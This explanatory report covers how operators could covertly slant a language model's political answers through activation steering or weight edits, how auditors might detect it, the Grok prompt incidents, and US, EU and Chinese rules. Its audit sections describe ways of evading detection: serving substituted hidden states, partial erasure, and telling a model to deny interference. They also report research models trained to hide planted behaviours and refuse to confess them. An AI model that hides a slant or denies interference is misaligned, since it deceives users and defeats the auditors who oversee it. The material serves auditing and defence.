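Sites that distribute open-weight models usually list each file's checksum, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A host that steers the model at runtime can show an auditor files with the right checksums and still serve slanted answers, because it stores the steering vector outside those files.

An auditor with access to the hidden states could detect the vector by running the same text through the service and a clean copy of the model, then subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. If the host adds αv after layer 13, the two sets would match up to that point and then differ by αv at every token. A hidden prompt would change the hidden states from the first layer, and an adapter's effect would vary from token to token. A difference that starts after a later layer and is the same at every token would therefore point to steering,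 and would give its layer, direction and strength.

This follows from the steering formula, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If the steering is conditional, the auditor also has to use text that triggers it. The host has to hand over the real hidden states, but a dishonest host could substitute states from an unsteered run.

A similar comparison works on fine-tuned models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Minder and others in which a language-model agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

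Someone who republishes a model can store a constant steering vector as a bias term. In Llama and Mistral models, the matrices that write to the residual stream have no biases, so the altered file would contain an extra list of 4,096 numbers. Anyone who listed the file's contents could notice it without having the original. GPT-2 already has biases there, so only their values would change, and an inspector would need the original to be sure of the change.

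In principle, the steering also doesn't need an extra parameter. If some weighted sum of a matrix's inputs, u·x, stays close to a constant c on every token, adding (α/c)vuᵀ to the matrix adds roughly αv, the scaled steering vector, to its output. Only a comparison with the original weights would reliably reveal that change.

### The trace of erasure in the weights

Erasure built into the weights leaves a more distinctive trace, which one can derive from the formula. Llama 3.1 8B has 65 matrices that write to the residual stream: two in each of its 32 layers, plus the table that turns tokens into their first hidden states. To erase a direction v of length 1 everywhere, the modifier replaces each such matrix W with

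W' = (I − vvᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ picks out the component along v. Multiplying out gives

W' − W = −v(vᵀW)

Every column of this difference is a multiple of v, so the difference has rank one. An inspector with the original model can subtract one version's weights from the other's and recover v from any of the 65 differences. A merged rank-16 adapter would leave differences of rank up to 16, normally with different directions in each matrix.

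An inspector without the original can use another property of the edited matrices. Because v has length 1,

vᵀW' = vᵀW − (vᵀv)vᵀW = 0

so no edited matrix writes anything along v. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix with columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). Erasure turns the columns into (1.28, −0.96) and (0.16, −0.12), and both have a projection of zero on v.

The inspector can search for an unknown v by computing M = Σ W'W'ᵀ over all the writing matrices. For a unit vector x, xᵀMx measures how strongly the matrices together write along x, and a standard eigenvalue routine finds the x that makes this smallest. One matrix may have a weak direction by accident, but 65 matrices are unlikely to share one. Rounding the weights to 16 bits would leave a remainder of roughly 0.2% of the usual size instead of an exact zero, but that should still be small enough to detect.

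An inspector who finds the direction still has to work out whether it is political. Running labelled texts through the edited model won't show this, because every hidden state now has a projection of about zero onto the direction. But the matrices that read from the residual stream are unchanged, so the inspector can add v back while the model runs and see how the answers change.

Someone modifying the model carefully could make the edit harder to detect. If they remove only 90% of the component, the matrices still write weakly along that direction instead of not at all, and a little further training might restore more of that output. With a LEACE-style edit, W' = (I − daᵀ)W, the two clues give different directions, because the weights differ from the original along d but the matrices no longer write along a.

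All of this is derived from algebra rather than experiment. The white-box audits below did not include this method, so how well it works on a real model with a politically motivated edit is untested.

### Auditing a model by steering it

An auditor with access to hidden states can use steering as a test. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested whether models' decisions depend on gender or race when they shouldn't. An ordinary black-box test changes words in the prompt, for example from "male" to "female". Their audit keeps those words neutral and changes the concept inside the model, using the method Cyberey and Evans used for refusal. It replaces the text's existing gender signal, ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂, with a new level λ, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Here v̂ is the gender vector scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average hidden state of neutral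 prompts. The auditor records the model's decision at each level and fits a straight line to the results. A slope near zero means that the decision doesn't depend on the concept.

The researchers ran the audit on simulated court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. For credit scoring, they used 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows the effect on the predicted chance of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rates men as the worse risk.

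| Model | Stated gender (black-box) | Names used by one sex (black-box) | Steering (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

With Llama 3.1, stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference, but steering suggested a clear bias. First names that are almost always male or female revealed a bias nearly as large. The steering test had therefore detected a dependence on gender that can affect real applications, since they include names.

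The court cases are harder to interpret. The only evidence was a remark by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points and the steering slope was 19.7. A race vector learned from other data gave a slope of only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones, the opposite of what the steering test indicated. Each test measures the response to a different signal, so the steering result isn't necessarily the correct one.

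Cyberey and colleagues did not test any political concepts. A political version of their study could use a party vector and check decisions where party should be irrelevant, such as screening job applicants or moderating posts.

Their audit also measures how far decisions move when the auditor steers the model, so it isn't designed to find steering that an operator has already applied. Constant steering by the operator changes the model's initial decisions more than it changes how much they respond to the auditor's steering. ρ would be more useful. If h₀ comes from a clean copy of the model, an operator who adds βv̂ to every hidden state at that layer raises ρ by β on every text. If the auditor computes h₀ on the steered model, the same shift appears in both h and h₀ and cancels out.

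### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Marks and others (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, which wasn't political.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, and two of the 14 planted behaviours are political. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and the other is scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. The researchers planted every behaviour by fine-tuning on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained the models not to admit it.

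The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each model, used whatever tool the researchers gave it, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses hidden states? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
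| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies begun by the auditor | No | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did worse than no tool because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. White-box tools helped on models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession, with an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

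Tools helped the agent considerably on one of the four versions of the model with a slant on AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe hidden states in words, and in 15 with text continuation. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers had used this model, among others, to develop and adjust their tools.

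Results on fine-tuned models may not carry over to steered ones. Text continuation worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour. A steered model has had no such training, so its continuations might be slanted but would be less likely to describe the slant. White-box tools could work better on steered models than on fine-tuned ones, since a constant vector might keep the same political features active on every prompt. But they would need hidden states from the running service. An auditor who ran them on the published weights would be examining an unsteered model.

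### Training a model to report steering

A model might also report that it is being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa used low-rank adapters to fine-tune seven open models to detect steering. They built a vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the hidden state for a prompt about the concept and subtracting the average hidden state for 152 household words. During training, they added a vector about two-thirds of the way through the model and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". A quarter of the examples had no vector or only random noise, so the correct answer was no. In another quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept.

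They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected, before training | Detected, after training | Also named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

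In this test, no model reported a vector in the 125 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%.

The researchers explain detection with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how hidden states normally vary. A push is easy to detect if it is strong or if it moves the hidden state in a direction along which it normally varies little. Suppose one entry of the hidden state has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another has 2.5. A push of 2 is 4 standard deviations in the first entry but only 0.8 in the second. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch about 95% of such pushes to the first entry and 6% to the second.

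The experiments showed the sharp threshold that the formula predicts. Gemma detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% of them at 1 and 94% at 2. A political vector applied at low strength could therefore go unnoticed.

Detection also depended on how the researchers had made the vector. With vectors of equal length, Gemma detected 91% of those made with logistic regression, the kind of probe Tam used, and 64% of those made with ridge regression, Kim and colleagues' method. It detected 1% of vectors made from the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Only the first two kinds point in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, so the model had learned to recognize vectors like those it was trained on rather than interference in general. The tests included vectors for objects, verbs and abstract nouns such as "justice", but no liberal or conservative vector, so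 detection of political steering is still unproven.

### Why detection didn't protect the models

The trained models were easier to steer than the originals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added vectors for wrong answers to 150 factual questions and counted how often the model gave the intended wrong answer. The rate was higher after training in all five models they tested this way, rising from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B. At the strongest setting, more than half of the original Qwen's answers were incoherent and so didn't count as successful steering. The trained version stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often.

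The training also had side effects. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% afterwards. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% of full strength preserved detection but raised the score only to 33.2%.

The researchers found that the later layers gradually turn different injected vectors toward a common direction, which leads the model to answer "yes". This process does not subtract the vector from the hidden state, so the model can report the steering while the vector continues to affect its output.

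### Models without special training

Some models occasionally notice an injected concept without this training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published in October 2025, reports experiments at Anthropic on nine Claude models. Lindsey told each model that he might inject a thought, sometimes added a concept vector, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to name the concept correctly and report the injection before mentioning the concept, since it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own text.

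Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't start answering yes, so the vectors weren't simply making it more agreeable. It did best on abstract nouns, including "justice" and "tradition", which is mildly encouraging for detecting political concepts.

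The success rate was much lower when Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The model said yes in 42% of steered conversations, but it also did so in 20% of unsteered ones, so a user couldn't conclude from a yes that the model was steered.

Later experiments found similar signals in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in Qwen-32B with vectors applied only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. The probabilities of the model's later answers still carried at most 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time. An auditor who can read token probabilities may therefore learn more than one who reads only the text.

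Models detect an injection more reliably than they identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was an especially common answer. A model steered toward conservative positions might similarly report an injected thought about apples. Such a report would be a reason to investigate, but it would not be evidence of a political slant.

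### Why an operator wouldn't use a detector

A covert operator has no reason to train its model to detect steering. The training takes about four hours on one GPU for each model, can damage other abilities, and would give users a way to discover the steering. Without this training, the seven open models detected less than 9% of vectors. If a model did sometimes detect the steering, the operator could turn the steering off whenever a user asked about it, or use the system prompt to tell the model to deny any interference.

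The detector could be more useful if someone other than the host trained it. A developer might publish an open-weight model that already reports injected vectors, so hosts who steered it would risk exposure. But a host could fine-tune the model to stop reporting them, or choose a vector of a kind it doesn't recognize. The model would also be easier to steer and more willing to answer harmful requests.

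### Proving what a host computed

Users of a hosted model would get a stronger guarantee from proof that the host ran the published model and nothing else. Secure hardware is one way to provide this proof. Some processors, including recent Nvidia data-centre chips, can run software in a protected area and sign a checksum of what they loaded. The user's device checks the signature before it sends a prompt.

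A checksum of the weights doesn't rule out steering, because the host could load the correct weights and add a vector in the serving code. The statement has to cover the code, the system prompt and every other file that can affect the hidden states. Someone independent also has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't steer the model.

A checker can also recompute the reply. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers used to choose each token. If the host reveals the seed and the full prompt, the checker can run the published model over the reply and see whether it would have picked the same token at each step.

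Suppose a mild vector changes 2% of the token choices, and numerical differences between machines change 0.2%. A 500-token reply would then contain about 10 mismatches if the host had steered the model and 1 if it hadn't. A rule that flagged five or more mismatches would catch 97% of the steered replies and wrongly flag 0.4% of the others. The 2% and 0.2% are assumptions, but the example shows how much the seed helps. A black-box audit needed 385 answers per version to detect a change on one topic, while this check could work on a single reply.

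Recomputation also helps detect conditional steering. The checker doesn't have to guess which topics trigger it, because a user can submit the conversation that seemed suspicious. However, the host must commit to the seed before it sees the prompt. Otherwise it could try many seeds and keep one that leads the unsteered model to give a slanted answer.

Numerical differences between machines are the main practical obstacle to verifying replies by recomputation, and *DiFR* addresses how to do so despite them. How mild a political vector such a check could catch is still unknown. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which the developer of a closed model would have to give to an independent auditor. Neither recomputation nor secure hardware would reveal a slant already in the weights.

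| Access | What an auditor can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | A slant, or a change from a reference version | Whether steering caused it |
| Weight files, without the original | An added bias term; probably a fully erased direction; some fine-tuned behaviours | Changes to existing biases; anything the host adds at runtime |
| Weight files, with the original | Any change to the weights, and the direction of a rank-one edit | The purpose of the change; anything the host adds at runtime |
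| Hidden states from the running service, with a clean copy | The layer, direction and strength of a vector | Conditional steering that the test texts don't trigger |
| A model trained to report steering | Strong vectors similar to those used in training | Weak or unfamiliar vectors; often the concept itself |
| Seed and full prompt for a reply, with a trusted copy | Whether the published model would have written that reply | The method used; a slant already in the weights |
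| Secure hardware and readable serving code | Code or files that steer the model | A slant already in the weights |

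## What do known cases of political tuning show, and what do the rules require to be disclosed?

As of December 2026, no deployed product is publicly known to have used activation steering to slant its political answers. In the documented cases, someone changed a system prompt or trained the model to follow a government's line. American, European and Chinese AI rules don't name activation steering. Some are broad enough to cover it, but they depend largely on companies reporting their own changes.

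The closest commercial example comes from the company CTGT, which removes political restrictions by finding internal features linked to refusal and adjusting them while the model runs. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 32% of 100 sensitive prompts before the change and 96% after it, by the company's own count, reported in VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions*. Anthropic also let the public try a steered model in May 2024, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Both companies announced what they had done, but a covert operator wouldn't, so the lack of known political cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

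### How Grok's prompt changes came to light

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. One was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that when another user asked why Grok was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

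xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its code review. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. The explanation comes from xAI alone. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

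In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed its own update to code outside the language model. The update, which was live for 16 hours, brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and one not to fear offending people who are "politically correct".

Steering could have produced some of the same warning signs. A strong vector applied to every prompt can push a model off topic, as the wedding vector did to GPT-2-XL. Users would notice that as quickly as they noticed the baseball reply. But a steered model would have no instruction to repeat, and publishing the system prompt, xAI's main transparency measure, would not reveal the vector.

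All three episodes were also clumsy. The February instruction named Musk, and the other two changes produced answers that were easy to notice. A mild slant limited to a few topics would probably attract less attention whatever the method, so the known cases may not be representative of all attempts.

Later tests of Grok show that a subtler slant is hard to interpret. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave each model 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues and collected just over 148,000 texts, which works out at three per model for each combination of task and issue. None of the models consistently favoured one party, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

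The Washington Post also tested six models, with American political questions. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33%, but on transgender rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* infers that someone probably intervened on certain topics. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show how Grok came to take that position. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model did this because it had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought.

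The Post's results also show that developers can intend a slant and fail to produce it. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

### Political limits in Chinese models

Chinese developers restrict political answers under published rules. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should test for compliance. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and culture.

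The limit on refusals gives developers a reason to train models to answer sensitive questions in an approved way. The limit may help explain why successive Qwen models shifted from refusing to answer to using official framing, as Frank measured, though his evidence doesn't establish the cause.

Users discovered these restrictions by asking about subjects such as Tiananmen. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so researchers could then study where the restrictions came from. Cyberey and Evans, for example, found that DeepSeek models often skipped their visible reasoning on sensitive prompts. If a company had added the restrictions only by steering the model on its own servers, users would still have seen the refusals, but a downloaded copy would have answered normally. Researchers could have noticed the difference but not identified its cause.

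China's rules call for providers to make their services more transparent and to label AI-generated content, but they don't require a service to tell users when a political restriction has shaped a particular answer. The general policy is public, but a user who receives an official account of an event gets no notice that the model would otherwise have written something else.

### Do slanted answers change readers' views?

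Experiments suggest that politically slanted chatbots shift users' views, at least in the short term. In a study by Jillian Fisher and others at the University of Washington, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed little-known political topics with a chatbot and used it to help divide a city's budget. Some used a version with a hidden instruction to answer as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) quotes Fisher as saying that people became more likely to mirror the model's bias after a few interactions, whichever party they supported.

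Two larger experiments measured support for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election:

| Experiment | Participants | What the model did | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and others (2024) | 935 registered voters | Discussed the candidates over five exchanges, without instructions to persuade | Kamala Harris's lead rose from 0.7 to 4.6 points |
| Lin and others (2025) | About 2,300 Americans | Argued for Harris | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale |
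| Lin and others (2025) | The same study | Argued for Trump | Likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards him |

Potter's result is more relevant to covert tuning, because the models weren't told to persuade anyone. If one voter in ten had such a conversation and the effect lasted until election day, the margin across the electorate would move by about 0.4 points. That could decide a close race, but the effect may fade, and voters who hear from several sources may shift less than participants in an experiment.

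None of these experiments used activation steering. Fisher's hidden instructions asked for radical positions, and Lin's chatbots argued openly for a candidate. A mild steering vector might have a much smaller effect, or readers might resist it less because they don't notice it. To find out, researchers could give readers steered and unsteered answers to the same questions and compare their views some weeks later.

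A chatbot can also give people different political answers when nobody has chosen a slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each participant asked the same questions in their own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's party.

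An audit like this could also help detect steering that varies between users, which a tester with one new account would miss. But the steering might continue with memory switched off, so the auditor would also need to compare different users' memory-off answers.

### What American rules ask sellers to reveal

The most direct American rule on political slant applies only to models that federal agencies buy. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A slanted model can therefore comply if the slant is disclosed.

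The ban concerns outputs, so it should cover a steering vector as well as biased training, but proving a violation would be harder. The order lets sellers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding weights or other sensitive technical data. A seller could hand over the genuine system prompt and good test results from an unsteered copy of the model without mentioning the vector.

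In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) requires agencies to ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs. None of these would necessarily mention steering.

Agencies may also ask for details such as system prompts, filters, bias tests and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If the seller didn't develop the model, agencies can ask about any extra controls that modify its output, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. Steering isn't among the guidance's examples, but it modifies the output, so an honest reseller should report it. The guidance has no equally clear item for a developer that steers its own model while the model runs.

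The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and its contract requirements don't apply to free open-source models. Agencies should still check these models before using them, but an agency could download a republished model with steering built into its weights and have no seller to question. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, put a narrower contract clause into effect on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency removed an earlier ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and "configure" plausibly includes steering. The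 government may also automatically test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

These tests would have the same limits as other black-box audits, and the clause's record-keeping rules wouldn't make up for those limits. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, systems that reason or search in several steps must provide a summary of the steps they record. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, and a vector added to the hidden states would not normally appear as a step. Contractors must also report whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that the clause covers notices of model changes, and that contractors may be responsible even for a model they don't control. A reseller would therefore have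 good reason to ask its supplier about steering.

### A proposed consumer rule

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy that would apply to products sold to the public. The agency argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue an undisclosed ideological objective. It calls any such deliberate influence "steering", whether done through training, prompts or activation steering. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes the proposal as covering any company that "trains or configures" a model for such a purpose.

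A company could avoid liability through disclosure, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) quotes the requirement that the notice "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". Few companies would want to show users such a notice, so in practice the policy might work more like a ban.

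The proposal exempts errors that arise from the limits of the technology, so the FTC would have to show that a slant was deliberate. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test to separate a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. But the agency has legal power to demand company records, and a steering configuration or an internal message could show whether a slant was deliberate when the model's answers can't. It would still need a reason to investigate. Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and by early September the agency had not said when it would adopt a final policy.

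### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. These conditions apply whatever the technical method, so the ban could cover steering. But a regulator would struggle to show that a slightly one-sided answer about taxes had caused significant harm to a particular reader or group.

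The act also classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. An openly partisan persuasion tool would fit this description, but an operator who presented a steered model as a general assistant would deny any such intention.

The "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

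Steering would fall far below that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, and finding a partisan direction from Tam's tweets would take less than a millionth of that. A small adapter would also fall below the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable sign that someone has built a substantially new model, but it is a poor measure of how much they have changed the model's politics. The ban on manipulation still applies below the threshold.

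| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it cover steering at runtime? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB guidance | Sellers to federal agencies | Probably, through its effect on outputs | The most relevant disclosures are optional |
| GSA clause | GSA contractors | Probably, as configuration | No record of internal changes required |
| FTC proposal | Companies selling AI to consumers | Yes, if deliberate and undisclosed | Not final as of September 2026; intent is hard to prove |
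| EU ban on manipulation | Providers and operators | Yes, if the other conditions are met | Requires significant harm |
| EU duties on model providers | Providers of general-purpose models | Usually not for someone who modifies a model | The threshold measures computing power |
| China's interim measures | Public AI services | Yes, through its effect on content | Require political limits without notice in each answer |

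### Should operators have to disclose steering?

The case for disclosure is that an operator knows whether it has added a steering vector, but users can't establish this from the model's answers. Voters have also begun to rely on chatbots for practical decisions. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) recounts how a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor asked Claude which ones fitted his values and finished his ballot in half an hour. If the operator had been steering the model politically, disclosure would have given him a reason to check the advice elsewhere.

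An operator can disclose that it steers answers on a given subject, in a given direction and for a given reason, without revealing the vector, the layer or the training examples. Companies may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but that objection is much weaker against such a statement than against publishing weights, where it is serious. Operators have a better argument for keeping some details private when steering blocks dangerous requests, because users could exploit those details. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence.

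Deciding which changes count as political is harder. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC that AI outputs are not inherently neutral and that companies have always shaped them. They also defended the removal of unlawful bias as a feature of these systems. The FTC, by contrast, cites Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as one that could push companies to distort outputs. If a lender erased gender from a model's hidden states so that the model treated male and female applicants alike, one official might call the change fair and another might call the same change an ideological distortion.

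Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. This doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre. By this standard, an answer that satisfies 55% of each side is more neutral than one that satisfies 80% of the left and 40% of the right, or one that satisfies 30% of each.

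Defining neutrality as equal approval from each political side lets researchers measure it with surveys. Someone still has to decide what the sides are, which is difficult in a country with eight parties, and equal approval doesn't make an answer true.

Requiring disclosure of changes would take less agreement about what is neutral than requiring neutrality would. A host could report that it steers a published model on immigration and show how its answers differ from those of the unsteered version. Readers could then decide whether the result is fair. This works best for open-weight models, which have a public version to compare with. A closed model's developer would have to choose the baseline, and could choose one that already had the slant it wanted.

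Many of the objections to the FTC's proposal concern free speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers how a developer shapes its model's answers to be a protected editorial decision, and gives the example of OpenAI making an overly flattering model less flattering. Free Press (2026), a group that campaigns on media policy, accepts that the agency can act against false claims about verifiable performance, but denies that it can dictate outputs. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) raise the First Amendment objection against the required disclaimer as well.

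The strength of that last objection depends on how the notice is worded. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. "We adjust this model's answers on immigration while it runs" is close to meeting that standard. A notice that the model isn't designed to give the best answer is much more of a judgment, and a company might sincerely dispute it.

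The government could also use neutrality rules to impose its own slant. The 2025 order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and gives no conservative example. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, warns that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. For its own purchases, the government can fairly argue that any buyer can choose what it pays for. But that argument doesn't apply to a consumer rule, under which officials could investigate a company for political answers they dislike.

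Free Press suggests giving independent researchers access to AI systems instead. If that access included the running service's hidden states, researchers could check a company's disclosures about steering without a government agency deciding which answers are neutral.
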